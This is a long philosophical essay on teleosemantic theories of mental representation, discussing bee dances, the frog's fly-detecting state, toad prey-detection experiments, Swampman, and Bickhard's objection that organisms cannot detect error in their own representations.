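1. Identify the consumer's function. Bees that follow dances bring back nectar, and this is the effect for which selection preserved their way of responding. Getting nectar is therefore what the response is for.
2. Ask how earlier bees performed that function on the occasions that led selection to preserve it. Millikan calls this the Normal way of performing it, with a capital N, and the circumstances it depended on are Normal conditions. Past followers got nectar by flying where the dance sent them, and this worked because there was nectar there.
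3. Find the mapping rule, which pairs each possible dance with the state of affairs that had to obtain for the followers to succeed in this way. To use round figures, suppose that each second of running sends the followers one kilometre, and that the angle of the run from the vertical is the angle at which they fly from the direction of the sun. The rule then pairs a run of t seconds at angle a with nectar t kilometres away at angle a from the sun.
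4. Apply the rule to a particular dance. A run of two seconds at 40 degrees to the right of vertical is true if and only if there is nectar two kilometres from this hive, 40 degrees to the right of the sun.

The rule systematically matches changes in the dance to changes in where the nectar has to be, so it covers dances that no bee has performed before, just as the chameleon's mechanism covers new backgrounds. The dance has this truth condition without anyone having to interpret it. The followers do interpret it in one sense, but Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, points out that they do this by acting in a way that suits a certain condition rather than by having a further thought about nectar, so no regress of interpreters begins.

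Past followers also needed air to fly through, so we might worry that the dance represents the presence of air. Defenders of Millikan answer that a representation's content includes only conditions specific to it. There is air around the hive whether or not a bee is dancing, so the dance does not represent it.

Unlike Dretske's strict definition of indication, Millikan's theory doesn't require a perfect correlation. Past dances need only have matched the position of nectar often enough for the followers' response to be beneficial overall. Many could have been wrong, even at the beginning.

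### False messages and broken messengers

Suppose a farmer mows the clover while a forager is flying home. The forager dances, and the followers fly to the place her dance indicates, which is now a mown field. The dance is false because there is no nectar at the place the mapping rule pairs with it. No mechanism in any of the bees has malfunctioned. The followers fail to get nectar because a Normal condition for getting it does not hold.

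Now suppose that the clover is still standing, but a parasite has damaged the forager's sense of gravity, and she runs at 90 degrees instead of 40. Part of her has malfunctioned, because it can no longer do what evolution selected it to do. Her dance is also false if nothing is flowering where it sends the followers. But if a lime tree happens to be in flower there, her dance is true by the mapping rule, even though the mechanism that produced it is broken. A damaged follower, in turn, might set off in the wrong direction after a true dance and find nothing. The theory therefore distinguishes misrepresentation, which depends on where the nectar is, from malfunction, which depends on whether a bee can do what evolution selected her to do.

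False messages can greatly outnumber true ones. Vervet monkeys in Kenya have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and respond by running into trees, looking up and looking down respectively. Papineau imagines that clouds and aeroplanes cause most of the eagle calls. Responding to them all could still be sensible, because a needless look at the sky does little harm and missing an eagle can be fatal. Suppose each look upwards reduces a monkey's fitness by one unit and escaping an eagle adds a thousand. Looking up at every call then increases its fitness overall even if 499 calls in 500 are false alarms. The call still means "eagle", because the benefit that preserved the response came only from calls made when there was an eagle.

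"Eagle, cloud or aeroplane" describes the causes of the call better, but clouds and aeroplanes contribute nothing to the benefit. The theory thus answers the disjunction problem in its original form. It also excludes "fly or pellet" for the frog, but it does not decide between "fly", "food" and other descriptions of what benefits the frog.

Beliefs that are useful because they are false seem harder to reconcile with the theory. Perhaps natural selection has disposed people to believe before a fight that they won't be injured, whatever the odds, because fighters who believe this don't flinch. If so, one function of the belief is to be present when the person is in danger, and the theory seems to imply that the belief is true then.

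Papineau replies that such a belief has two functions. In *The Teleological Theory of Representation* he imagines Cuthbert Coward, who would much rather stay unhurt than win. Someone persuades Cuthbert that he won't be injured, so he joins the battle and is injured. His belief has performed its special function of making him fight, but not the usual function of beliefs, which is to help their owner get what he wants. It would have had to be true to do that. Papineau holds that only the usual function determines content. He has a good reason to treat it differently, since all beliefs share it and only a few have a function like bolstering courage. But selection favoured both effects, so selection alone doesn't settle which one determines content.

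### States that describe and direct at once

The belief that there is food in the fridge can lead to different actions. A hungry person may open the fridge because of it, and someone on a diet may leave the room. Bees respond to another bee's dance in one way, by flying to the place it indicates. In 1995 Millikan called states of this kind pushmi-pullyu representations, after the animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories with a head at each end. They describe how things are and also direct what to do, without needing a further state to connect the two. She thinks they are more primitive than beliefs, which only describe, and desires, which only direct.

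One of the two contents can be satisfied when the other is not. There may be nectar at the place while rain keeps all the followers in the hive, so the dance is true but fails as a direction. Or the followers may go where the dance directs them and find a mown field, in which case the dance was false. Similarly, someone can carry out an order that is based on a mistaken assumption, though that assumption is usually a separate belief of the person who gives the order.

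A sceptic may doubt that the descriptive half exists. A beaver that senses danger slaps its tail on the water, and nearby beavers dive. Millikan takes the splash to mean that there is danger here and now. The sceptic can reply that the splash only makes beavers dive, so we could equally translate it as "Dive!", which is neither true nor false. The sceptic can still agree that diving is useful only when there is danger. Sneezing is likewise useful only when there is something in the nose, yet few people would say that the nerve signal that triggers a sneeze represents the presence of dust.

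On this theory, the command "Dive!" explains why the beavers went under, while descriptive content explains why going under saved their lives on some occasions and wasted their energy on others. Papineau thinks that ascriptions of content in general serve to explain why actions achieve their results, as well as why they occur. He is also willing to accept that a state that only ever triggers avoidance represents the danger it is there to avoid.

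This answer justifies giving the splash a success condition. It less clearly justifies calling that condition a description, because the sneeze has a success condition too. If the signal for a sneeze passes between a producer and a consumer that evolved together, Millikan's theory seems to count it as a representation. Tyler Burge has objected that standard teleosemantics is too liberal in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stricter condition from Shea's later work, which requires a system to produce its outcome in response to a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes doesn't meet this condition, but one that also closes them when the light changes barely meets it.

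The bee's dance more plausibly describes something, even though it too leads to only one kind of action. If the run is turned by ten degrees, the followers fly ten degrees to one side, and they succeed only if the nectar has shifted by the same amount. The dance thus distinguishes one place from thousands of others, which the command "Fly!" would not do. The sceptic might expand the command to "Fly two kilometres that way!", but this still omits what the bees need to find there. A splash varies only in when and where it occurs, and it doesn't distinguish a wolf from a bear, because diving works equally well against both. So a state tied to one action can still represent something about the world, but its content can be no more specific than the action's success requires.

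### Swampman and the accidental lion

If content depends on past selection, the states of a creature without a past have no content. The best-known example is one Donald Davidson raised in 1987 against his own theory of content. Lightning strikes a swamp, and by coincidence the molecules there form an exact physical copy of Davidson. The copy, Swampman, walks out, greets Davidson's friends and appears to discuss philosophy with them. But no process of selection or learning produced his brain states, so on Millikan's and Papineau's theories they have no functions and therefore no content. When he looks at a tree and utters the words "That's a tree", he has no true belief about it, and if he is looking at only a painted tree, he has no false belief either.

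Millikan had already discussed an accidental human double in 1984. Another version of the case involves a lion that forms by chance in the corner of a room and matches a zoo lion molecule for molecule. Its heart pumps blood, but pumping is not the heart's function, because this heart does not exist as a result of earlier hearts pumping. If the heart stops, the lion will die, but nothing in it will have malfunctioned. If both lions pounce on a shadow in exactly the same way, only the zoo lion has misrepresented anything.

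Many philosophers find this absurd, but Millikan and Karen Neander reply that the intuition is mistaken. In nature, nothing as intricate as an eye exists without a history of selection, so we habitually infer a function from how a thing looks, and this habit misleads us when the thing arose by chance. They compare the theory to the discovery that water is H2O. In 1700 anyone could have imagined water made of something else, but water could not really have been made of anything else. In the same way, people can imagine an accidental creature with beliefs even if having beliefs requires a history.

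This reply is more convincing for hearts than for minds. If consciousness depends only on the brain's present state, then a tomato in front of Swampman looks red to him, and that experience already seems to have content. Neander has denied that consciousness brings content with it, and Dretske has denied that consciousness depends only on the brain's present state.

Papineau defends teleosemantics differently, without trying to show that a Swampman with beliefs is impossible. He says the theory would be false if one existed, but none does, and the theory is about what representation consists in for actual creatures, all of which have a history of selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Peter Schulte's objection that this concedes too much, because if a creature without a history of selection could have beliefs, then having beliefs can't simply consist in having the right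 history.

Papineau's defence includes a comparison with watches. We could define a watch as any portable object that matches the time of day, whoever or whatever made it. That definition would have little point, since every actual watch has a designer, and nobody can work out what its parts do without asking what the designer meant them to do. This gives biologists a good reason to study the history of a representational system, but Papineau admits that the reason is practical and that an investigator could in principle learn how such a system works by observing it in the present. Other theorists, including Nanay in later work, keep the link between content and function but define functions without reference to history, for instance by what would contribute to an organism's fitness now.

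The Swampman case may matter less than the attention it has received suggests. If learning can create functions, as Papineau and Dretske both think, Swampman will start to acquire contents as soon as his successes and failures begin to shape what he does. Bickhard uses a similar case to argue that a history can't give an organism content it could use if that history makes no difference to how the organism works now.

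Millikan's and Papineau's theories give states a truth condition that needs no interpreter, so long as past selection determines which benefit counts. They don't require the agent to be able to detect error. A bee's dance that directs others to a mown field is false even if none of the followers returns to the hive, and Ramsey's chicken will never discover that the caterpillar it left alone was harmless. *The Teleological Theory of Representation* concludes that a whole community could be wrong about something most of the time, because a belief's truth condition is the condition under which acting on it succeeds, which may differ from the conditions in which people form it. The theories also don't require the agent to understand error, since bees can send and use false messages without knowing that messages can be false.

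## What the frog's state says, and whether a frog can find out it was wrong

Theories that tie content to past benefit can rule out "fly or pellet", because pellets never fed a frog. They still leave several possible contents, mainly that there is a fly, that there is frog food, and that there is a small dark moving thing. Whether the frog was wrong about the pellet depends on which of these is the content of its state.

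The table applies each of them to four episodes: the frog catches an ordinary fly, swallows a pellet, swallows a fly so poisonous that the frog vomits and gets no nourishment, and shoots its tongue at a healthy fly, which darts away.

| Content of the frog's state | Fly | Pellet | Poisoned fly | Missed fly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There is a fly" | True | False | True | True |
| "There is frog food" | True | False | False | True |
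| "There is a small dark moving thing" | True | True | True | True |

If the state means "small dark moving thing", the frog made no mistake in any of the episodes. If it means "fly", the frog was wrong about the pellet but right about the poisoned fly. If it means "frog food", the frog was wrong about both.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two reasons why natural selection doesn't obviously favour one row. First, Fodor imagined a habitat where all flies, and only flies, are small, dark and moving. Snapping at flies and snapping at small dark moving things would be equally useful to frogs there. The second reason applies even in a more realistic habitat. The frog's detector responded to small dark moving things, which helped the frog catch them, which fed it, which helped it survive and breed. Selection preserved the detector because of that whole chain, so a theory has to explain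 why one link, and not another, determines the content.

### Worms and antiworms

Biologists have studied what triggers this kind of behaviour most closely in the common toad. Ewert, Borchers and v. Wietersheim (1978), in *Question of Prey Feature Detectors in the Toad's Bufo bufo (L.) Visual System*, compared how toads and their nerve cells respond to simple moving shapes. In the behavioural tests, black shapes moved horizontally at a constant speed against a white background, 70 millimetres from the toad's eye. The researchers started with a square with sides of 2.5 millimetres and stretched it by up to ten times, either along its direction of movement, to make a stripe that travelled lengthwise like a worm, or at right angles to the movement, to make an upright stripe they called an "antiworm".

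A toad that has spotted prey first turns towards it, so the researchers counted how many times per minute each of 20 toads turned. The toads preferred worms to antiworms of the same size, and they turned towards an antiworm less often the taller it was. The researchers scored this preference by dividing the difference between the two responses by their sum. For instance, a toad that made 30 turns towards a worm and 10 towards the matching antiworm would score 0.5, and one that ignored the antiworm would score 1.

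They then looked for nerve cells whose firing followed the same pattern. They compared six classes: three in the retina, one in the thalamic-pretectal region, and two in the optic tectum, a part of the midbrain that receives signals from the eye. With worms, the firing of every class correlated with the toads' turning at 0.9. With antiworms, the correlations ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. Only a class of tectal cells called T5(2), of which the researchers had recorded 18, reached 0.9 for both. Each correlation compares curves based on just five stripe lengths, so these figures are weaker evidence than they seem.

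Later experiments give better evidence that the T5(2) cells help control the behaviour. Ewert's *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads* describes recordings from freely moving toads. A T5(2) cell fired rapidly just before the toad turned towards a worm, but an antiworm produced only one or two impulses and the toad stayed still. Electrical stimulation of the tectum near these cells made toads turn or snap with no prey in view. Damage to the pretectal thalamus, which normally inhibits the tectum, abolished the preference for worms in both the cells and the toads. The preference is much weaker in water frogs, so the results may not apply in detail to the philosophers' frog.

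Ewert calls the T5(2) cells prey detectors because their firing reflects how likely an object is to belong to the toad's category of prey. But Ewert defines that category by what toads hunt, which includes black stripes, so the name doesn't settle whether the firing means "food".

### Neander's case for visible features

Karen Neander uses research of this kind to argue that the frog's state represents only visible features. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that her theory concerns what a sensory system has the function of responding to. A system responds to something when that thing causes it to change state. The frog's visual system responds to small, dark, moving things, and selection preserved it partly because it does. It doesn't respond to nutritional value, since an inedible object that looked the same would have the same effect. Selection can't have favoured a sensitivity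 the system never had, so the content is roughly "small dark moving thing".

The light entering the eye also causes the state, but Neander excludes the light as the state's content. Selection favoured responding to the light because that was a way of responding to the object, and not the other way around.

Neander also argues that scientists need the content she proposes to explain how a toad tells a worm from an antiworm. Neither stripe is edible, so a state that meant "food" would be false of both, and its truth or falsity would not explain why the toad turned towards one of them. The explanation depends on shape and direction of movement. This is a good argument about the early stages of vision, but a zoologist may also want to explain why toads hunt at all, and that explanation involves food.

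Todd Ganson also raised a technical objection in 2021, that animals judge distance from cues that are correlated with distance but not caused by it. A theory that counts only causes has trouble allowing that these animals see how far away things are, as a frog must before it shoots out its tongue.

Some critics worry that Neander leaves too little room for error, because on her theory a frog that swallows a pellet has represented it correctly. But her theory does count some states as false, such as when frogs with a damaged thalamus snap at an experimenter's hand or their own limbs, which are not small dark things. Healthy toads may make mistakes too. Ewert reports that when a white stripe moves lengthwise across a black background, toads aim at its trailing end and usually snap behind it. If the toad's state represents the prey's location as well as its appearance, it could be false here.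 Some missed flies would then count as errors, contrary to the table, which is based on the assumption that the frog's state represented the fly's location correctly.

### The case for food, and the kimu

On Millikan's theory, the state means "frog food", because in the past shooting out the tongue fed frogs only when there was food in front of them. Papineau once held that such a simple animal's state has no determinate content, but by 2016 he had a theory close to Millikan's, which also seems to imply that the state means food.

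Besides finding food, a frog needs to avoid infected flies and nearby crows. Neander objected that Millikan's theory would therefore make the state mean "uninfected food with no crow about", and so on without end. Millikan replied that the state could mean this only if the frog's eye picked up signals carrying that information, and there are no such signals. This reply is risky for her because the eye has no signal for nourishment either, except that small dark moving things are usually nourishing. If most flies are healthy, such things are usually healthy food too. Manolo Martínez has also criticised the reply.

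In 1992 Paul Pietroski used an imaginary species, the kimu, to argue that the contents Millikan's theory assigns to mental states are implausible. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state, B, that occurs when they see something red. They enjoy this state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to look at the rising sun or at red flowers. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because the climbers escape them. Pietroski thinks B obviously means that there is something red. On Millikan's theory it means that there are no snorf here, although a kimu might never have seen a snorf and might not recognise one standing in front of it. If someone planted a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would eagerly walk in among them.

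Millikan accepts the consequence. She distinguishes the properties that cause a state from those it represents, and asks how else a tortoise could think there is food in some direction, since nobody can see that a thing is nutritious. Carolyn Price adds that her own interpretation makes the kimu more rational, because avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing something red. In an earlier version of her encyclopedia entry, quoted in the blog post *Teleological doubts* (2010), Neander replies that wanting to watch the sunrise is reason enough to climb a hill. She also finds Price's explanation of the flag peculiar, because the kimu would have to be reliably mistaking places full of snorf for places free of them.

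The flag shows that red is what attracts the kimu, but Millikan never denied this. A frog will likewise snap at a pellet, and that alone doesn't prove that its state means "small dark moving thing". A more important difference is that the kimu who survive may never have contact with snorf, while a frog tastes and digests what it catches. This makes it easier to believe that the frog's state is about food, but the reason depends on what happens after the frog snaps, and neither Millikan nor Neander requires the frog to learn anything from that.

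Other philosophers have looked for a compromise. Nicholas Agar proposed "small dark moving frog food", which, like "frog food", is false of the pellet. Martínez, and later Marc Artiga in 2019, preferred "fly", arguing that belonging to a natural kind explains why things with the right look so often nourish the frog. Karl Bergman argued in 2021 that we can leave the content indeterminate. He compares this indeterminacy to vagueness and thinks it need not spread to human beliefs. His view would explain why the dispute has lasted so long, but if the state doesn't definitely mean either "food" or "small dark moving thing", it is also indeterminate whether the frog was wrong about the pellet.

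### Macbeth's dagger and the beehive

Fodor thought that the frog also differs from us in being unable to recover from its mistake. In *Representationalism and Rationality*, Bielecka and Miłkowski quote a passage in which he compares the frog with Macbeth, who sees a dagger that isn't there. Macbeth sometimes makes this mistake, and Fodor might too, but both can recover from it. Fodor wrote that frogs "have no way at all" of telling flies from the small round shot used in air guns. Bielecka and Miłkowski take him to mean that being able to detect an error is evidence that the content belongs to one's own psychology. Fodor did little with this idea, but it became central for Bickhard.

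In the play, Macbeth tries to grasp the dagger and can't, so he has a second way of checking what he sees. A frog might have something similar if the result of one snap could change how it treats the next object of that kind. Cott (1936), in *The Effectiveness of Protective Adaptations in the Hive Bee*, tested this in common toads. He starved 34 of them for a week and then offered them live bees twice a day for seven days. They ate 45 bees on the first day, then 41, 18, 10, 8, 3 and 0 on the days that followed. Ten of the toads ate one bee and no more after that.

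Cott then kept 18 of the toads without food for a fortnight and repeated the trials. In the first week, 16 of these toads had eaten 87 bees. This time 9 of them ate 36, so they had at least partly remembered. The toads readily ate the mealworms he offered after each experiment, which rules out a simple loss of appetite.

Cott's thesis, *The Problem of Adaptive Coloration with Special Reference to the Anura*, follows some of the toads individually. He placed them on the landing platform of a hive. Toad 20 pounced on a bee, leapt wildly, and began to gulp, apparently because the bee had stung her. She ate no more bees in either experiment, though she ate 12 mealworms after each. Toad 19 never ate a bee. Bees stung her on her first visit, once on the leg, and on most of the following days she fled from the platform. She may have learned to fear the hive, and the mealworm test can't rule this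 out because Cott offered mealworms only after the visits to the hive had ended. Fear of the hive is a less likely explanation for toad 18, who ate eleven bees in three days and on later visits watched other bees go by without striking. But mealworms look nothing like bees, so the experiments don't show how finely a toad can learn to tell prey apart.

Toads may not learn to avoid every insect that hurts them. Mergler and Gall (2020), in *Has the indestructible insect met its match?*, offered toads velvet ants, wasps with wingless females and a very painful sting. In 12 of 22 trials the toad swallowed the insect, and eight of these toads later regurgitated it alive. Regurgitation doesn't show that a toad will act differently next time. Preliminary observations suggested that American toads might be unable to learn to recognise the insect's warning colours, but the main experiment couldn't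 test this because each toad took part only once.

Cott's results show that toads can change their behavior after a bad experience with prey, but not that the toads discovered a falsehood. On Neander's account, the toad's state represents something small, dark and moving. A bee fits that description, so the state was true when the toad snapped. If the state represented food, it may also have been true, since the bee was probably digestible. On either reading, the toad may have learned to respond differently to a true state. The sting would be evidence that the state was false if the state represented the bee as safe to eat, or if, as Bickhard proposes, it represented a chance to flick the tongue and eat.

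Fodor's pellets don't sting either, so a frog that swallowed one could learn only that no nourishment followed. The nearest evidence comes from Ewert's laboratory experiments with dummies. A toad shown the same worm-like dummy repeatedly eventually stops responding, though a dummy of the same size with different markings may bring back the full response. Ewert attributes this to habituation, a form of learning that requires only repetition. To find out whether the absence of food matters, an experimenter could feed a second group of toads whenever they snapped at the dummy, and see whether they went on snapping for longer.

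It would also help to know what changes in a toad's brain after a bee stings it. Hand-feeding can teach toads to hunt things they would normally ignore, but Ewert reports that their original preference returns if researchers inactivate part of the forebrain. This suggests that the learning adjusted the prey-detecting circuit from outside without erasing its inborn selectivity. Researchers could record from T5(2) cells before and after a sting. If the cells stopped firing for bees but still fired for mealworms, the toad would have revised the state that guides its snapping. If they fired as before and the toad held back, it would have changed only how it uses that state.

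Neither result would show that the earlier state was false, because that depends on the state's content. On Neander's theory, as on Millikan's, the state has a truth condition without anyone interpreting it, but the toad need not be able to tell when the state is false. Cott's toads did register that something had gone wrong, which they could do without understanding that they had made a mistake. Whether they registered an error in their own state depends on whether its content had anything to do with what happened after they snapped.

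## Bickhard's objection that an organism cannot check its own content, 1993 to 2009

Cott's toads stopped eating bees after being stung, but it was unclear whether they had found out that one of their own states was false. Bickhard argues that if Dretske, Millikan or Fodor is right about content, no animal could ever find this out. Since animals do learn from their mistakes, he concludes that all three are wrong. His argument depends on what he calls system-detectable error, the requirement that an agent be able to detect errors in its own representations without an observer's help. In *The Interactivist Model*, he adds that detecting them "however fallibly and occasionally" is enough. Other philosophers in the field had required only that a representation could be false.

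### Why error should be detectable

One of Bickhard's reasons is that errors can guide behaviour only if something in the agent responds to them. A thermostat keeps a room warm by responding to the gap between the set temperature and the one it measures. Without that response, the room would be at the right temperature only by luck. Bickhard thinks learning also depends on responding to error. An animal that can't detect error may still change over time, as a caterpillar does when it becomes a butterfly, but he would say it is following a design it already had.

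His other reason is that a state can be true for a system only if it can also be false for that system, and that a state which can be neither represents nothing for the system. The reading of the thermometer on the sunlit wall is wrong for a person who wants to know the air temperature, but it is neither right nor wrong for the thermometer. If only a zoologist could discover that the frog's state was false, the state would likewise be neither true nor false for the frog.

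This reasoning depends heavily on the meaning of "for". A slow poison is bad for a frog even if the frog never detects it. A state might likewise be false for the frog because the frog acts on it and suffers the consequences, even if the frog can't discover the error. Bickhard therefore needs another premise, which his definition of content provides. *Representational Content in Humans and Machines* (Bickhard, 1993) describes content as the system's knowledge of what a representation is supposed to represent. On this definition, content that the frog can't access isn't content for the frog.

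The same paper criticises what it calls "observer semantics". A zoologist notices that certain activity in a frog's retina or brain goes with certain patterns of light, and concludes that the activity represents the light. Bickhard says the frog itself knows nothing about patterns of light, even if the connection helps it catch flies. This is a fair warning against attributing an observer's knowledge to an animal, but it doesn't refute someone who, like Dennett, denies that content is a kind of knowledge. Dennett separates what a state means to a system from whether the system is in a position to know it.

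### The comparison an organism can't make

Bickhard's papers give the argument in slightly different forms, which can be combined as follows:

1. To detect that one of its states is false, an organism has to compare what the state should represent with what is actually there.
2. According to Millikan and Dretske, what a state should represent depends on a history of selection or learning. According to Fodor, it depends on how the state's possible causes depend on one another.
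3. An organism has no access to this history or to these dependencies.
4. It therefore has no access to what its state should represent.
5. Even if it had, it could find out what is there only by forming another representation, which might also be false.
6. So if any of these theories is true, no organism can detect that one of its states is false.
7. Some organisms can detect this, because they learn from error.
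8. So none of these theories is true.

The frog thus can't check whether its state is true, for two reasons. It has no access to what its ancestors ate, which gave the state its content, and it can examine the pellet only through senses that may already have misled it.

The difficulty about examining the pellet is an old sceptical argument. The sceptic says that to check whether a belief about a distant tower is true, a person would have to step outside her own representations and compare them with the tower. Nobody can do this, so the sceptic concludes that nobody can tell whether their representations are true. The developmental psychologist Jean Piaget raised a similar difficulty for the idea that the mind copies the world, since the mind would have to know the world already to copy it. Bickhard treats the sceptic's argument as a test for theories of representation. He thinks its conclusion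 must be false because animals do learn, and he blames the conception of representation that leads to it.

The sceptic's argument has less force if error detection can be fallible, as Bickhard allows. Suppose a frog looks at an object twice, from different angles, and each look has an independent one-in-ten chance of being wrong about whether the object is food. A mechanism that responded to disagreement between the looks would catch 90 per cent of the first look's errors, because the second look would be right that often, and it would use only the frog's own representations. It would also raise false alarms, since the looks would disagree 18 times in 100 and the first would be right in half of those cases.

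Bielecka and Miłkowski (2020), in *Error Detection and Representational Mechanisms*, defend a version of teleosemantics in which mechanisms detect error by checking whether representations cohere. If such a mechanism exists, they argue, the truth or falsity of a representation makes a causal difference to the system. Bickhard could reply that the mechanism responds to a conflict between two states without access to their contents, but it may not need access so long as the conflict usually arises because one of the states is false. A more serious limitation is that two representations that are wrong for the same reason will agree, so the mechanism will not detect the error.

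### Dretske's bird and Millikan's frog

Dretske writes that an inner state is recruited to cause a movement because of what it indicates. In his example, a state N comes to control a young bird's pecking because N correlates with flies. Bickhard objects that this "because" can't be causal. The correlation between N and flies is not inside the bird, and the bird has no access to it, so he thinks it can't affect what happens inside the bird.

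This objection seems mistaken. The correlation consists of many occasions when N fired and a fly was present, and those were the occasions when pecking brought the reward that changed the bird. These events can have their effects without the bird knowing about the correlation.

Bickhard also says that Dretske makes representation depend on what best explains an animal's behaviour, and that this requires someone to do the explaining. If representation depended on an explainer, much as marriage and money depend on people's attitudes, the explainer's own representations would need a further explainer. But an explanation can be correct before anyone gives it. The moon caused tides long before there were astronomers, and N's past correlation with flies could explain the bird's pecking even if no one ever studied the bird.

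Bickhard grants that Millikan can explain how a state can be false. She locates its content in the past and the pellet is in the present, so the two can fail to match. He objects that the frog could never tell that the state was false. He accepts that the state originated in the past, as nearly everything did. But two frogs with very different histories could work in exactly the same way now, so nothing in a frog's present workings can depend on which history it had.

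Millikan can accept this without giving up her account of truth and falsity. When bees follow a dance to a mown field, they find no nectar, whether or not they know how dancing evolved. They might then return to the hive or ignore the next similar dance. Her theory doesn't imply that they will, and it doesn't explain why their response would count as detecting a false dance. But it allows that they could respond in these ways and that the response could count as detection.

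### Cummins's toy car

Robert Cummins proposed in 1996 that representations have the same structure as what they represent. According to Millikan's *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes*, he holds that a representation represents everything to which it is isomorphic. Two things are isomorphic if their parts can be paired so that the relations among the parts of one match those among the parts of the other. A structure is correct or incorrect only when a system applies it to a target, the thing it should match on that occasion. For example, a chess program makes an error if it should produce a structure that matches the current position on the board but produces one that matches a different position.

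Bickhard tests this theory on one of Cummins's examples, a toy car with a slot for a card. A groove runs along the card, shifting from side to side. As the card moves into the car, a peg follows the groove and turns the front wheels. If the groove has the same structure as the route through a maze, the car will get through the maze, and the card seems to represent the route.

Bickhard objects that the card has this structure only in relation to the peg. If the car instead had a sensor that read changes in magnetisation along the groove, the same card might steer it on a completely different course. Millikan argues more generally that there are indefinitely many ways to divide a card into parts and choose relations among them, so with enough freedom one can match it to anything. She thinks the right match depends on how selection or learning has designed the user to read such things. She also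 finds it peculiar that, for Cummins, a representation can be correct even if it is upside down for its user and the system breaks down trying to use it.

Bickhard also objects that Cummins doesn't address what determines the target that a card should match. If the goal is to hit the wall at a certain point, a card that takes the car safely through the maze is the wrong card. The objection is not quite fair, since according to Millikan, Cummins proposes to derive targets from a theory of natural functions such as hers. But a system would then have no more access to its target than the frog has to its selection history, so Bickhard's objection to Millikan would apply to Cummins too.

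A small addition to the car shows how a system could learn without making the comparison Bickhard describes. Suppose an engineer fits the car with a bumper switch and a stack of cards. Whenever the car hits a wall, it returns to the start, drops its card and takes the next one. It keeps any card that gets it to the end. If one of the cards has the right groove, the car will eventually run the maze reliably, without anything in it having compared a groove with the maze.

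The car's learning is very limited, and Bickhard might say the engineer designed all of it in advance. But he can't insist that every agent compare its content with the world, because his own theory has the agent compare the inner outcome it expected with the one it got. Dretske and Millikan could add a similar comparison to their theories. They would then have to explain why a failure is evidence about a state's content, since a car with a loose wheel would also hit the wall. Neither has explained this, but that is a weaker criticism than Bickhard's claim that their theories make error detection impossible.

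### Internal and external relations

Bickhard thinks these theories share a deeper fault, which he describes in terms of internal and external relations. A relation is internal to a thing if the thing couldn't be what it is without that relation. An arc of a circle, for example, couldn't be that arc without its relation to the centre. A book's relation to its shelf is external, because it would be the same book on another shelf. The distinction has nothing to do with whether the related things are inside the head.

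A pattern of neural firing is externally related to its causes, correlations and history, because the same pattern could have occurred without them. Bickhard infers that nothing about the firing requires it to have any particular content, so something must add the content. In Morse code, three dots stand for the letter S only because people who already understood the letter chose the dots to replace it. He thinks natural correlations need interpreters too. The number of neutrinos a detector counts in a mine is a sign of fusion in the sun only to physicists who already know about neutrinos, fusion and the connection between them. If all content came from earlier content in this way, none could have arisen.

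An interpreter who relies on correlations also has too many things to choose from. Brain activity caused by a table is also correlated with the light reaching the eye, the table as it was yesterday, the factory that made it, and the supernova that produced its materials. Bickhard says that nothing about the activity itself identifies the table as the thing the activity represents.

Millikan and Dretske can agree that the firing doesn't determine its own content, but it doesn't follow that an interpreter must supply it. A woman is her grandmother's granddaughter because of past events, and nobody has to interpret her as one. An exact physical copy of her would not be a granddaughter. In teleosemantics, content also depends on past events and needs no interpreter. The frog doesn't need to interpret the firing before it snaps, because the firing triggers the snap directly. Bickhard is right,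 however, that the woman couldn't discover who her grandmother was just by examining herself.

### Functions without present effects

Bickhard also argues that functions which depend on history are epiphenomenal, meaning that they have no effects. His example is the accidental lion, which behaves just like its double in the zoo, although on Millikan's theory only the zoo lion's organs have functions. In a more realistic case he gives, an organ starts doing something useful with no history of selection for doing it. After enough generations it has that history, and therefore a function, though it may be doing exactly what it did at the start. If content depends on functions of this kind, it has no effects either.

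Bickhard adds that the historical theory is circular, because selection favours an organ only if it is already useful, and being useful is a way of performing a function. In his view, a part serves a function if it now helps keep the organism alive, so the accidental lion's heart serves one from its first beat. A defender of Millikan can reply that selection requires only that some animals leave more offspring than others, which is a causal fact that can be stated without calling anything useful.

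The charge that functions have no effects is harder to answer. History can explain why a mechanism exists. A frog's nerves and muscles explain why its tongue shot out a moment ago, while the meals of earlier frogs explain why frogs have nerves and muscles connected that way. Dretske draws the same contrast between triggering causes and structuring causes. Bickhard accepts that history explains how the mechanism arose, but denies that it is part of how the mechanism works now.

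The lion example supports him on this point. After pouncing on a shadow, both lions may hesitate the next time they see one. Only the zoo lion's state was false, but that difference doesn't explain why either lion hesitated. Her theory may still be correct about what makes a state false, but it is less promising as an account of how falsehood affects what an animal does next.

The issue has come up again in the philosophy of neuroscience, where Hacohen (2022) argues in *The Problem with Appealing to History in Defining Neural Representations* that historical accounts have anti-representationalist consequences, even though representations seem to play a major role in neuroscientific explanations. According to the online directory PhilPeople, Hacohen's alternative uses Cummins's account of function and makes neural representation depend on explanatory context. This avoids the appeal to history,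 but Bickhard would probably object that it makes representation depend on an observer again.

### A creature that is always wrong

Comparing two looks doesn't help a creature whose looks are all wrong in the same way. Mendelovici (2016), in *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation*, defines this situation precisely. A representation R of a property P reliably misrepresents for an organism if and only if:

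1. R represents P.
2. Whenever the organism uses R to attribute P to something, the resulting representation is false.
3. These attributions reliably occur together with some type of condition in the world.

If nothing in the world is coloured, the experience of red meets all three conditions. The vervets' eagle call does not, because some calls are true even if most are false alarms. A creature that reliably misrepresents colour can also have true thoughts about it, for instance that red is more like orange than like blue.

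Mendelovici is most interested in what she calls clean cases, in which the false state is useful, persists across generations and has a robust causal connection to something in the world. Teleosemantics allows reliable misrepresentation for a while after an environment changes. Suppose a state helped an animal's ancestors because it accompanied property P, but P has disappeared and property Q now produces the state. The state is false at first. If responding to Q is useful, selection will begin to preserve the response for that reason, and the state will come to represent Q and be true. Marc Artiga, who defended teleosemantics against Mendelovici in 2013, agrees that the theory excludes clean cases but doesn't think this is a problem.

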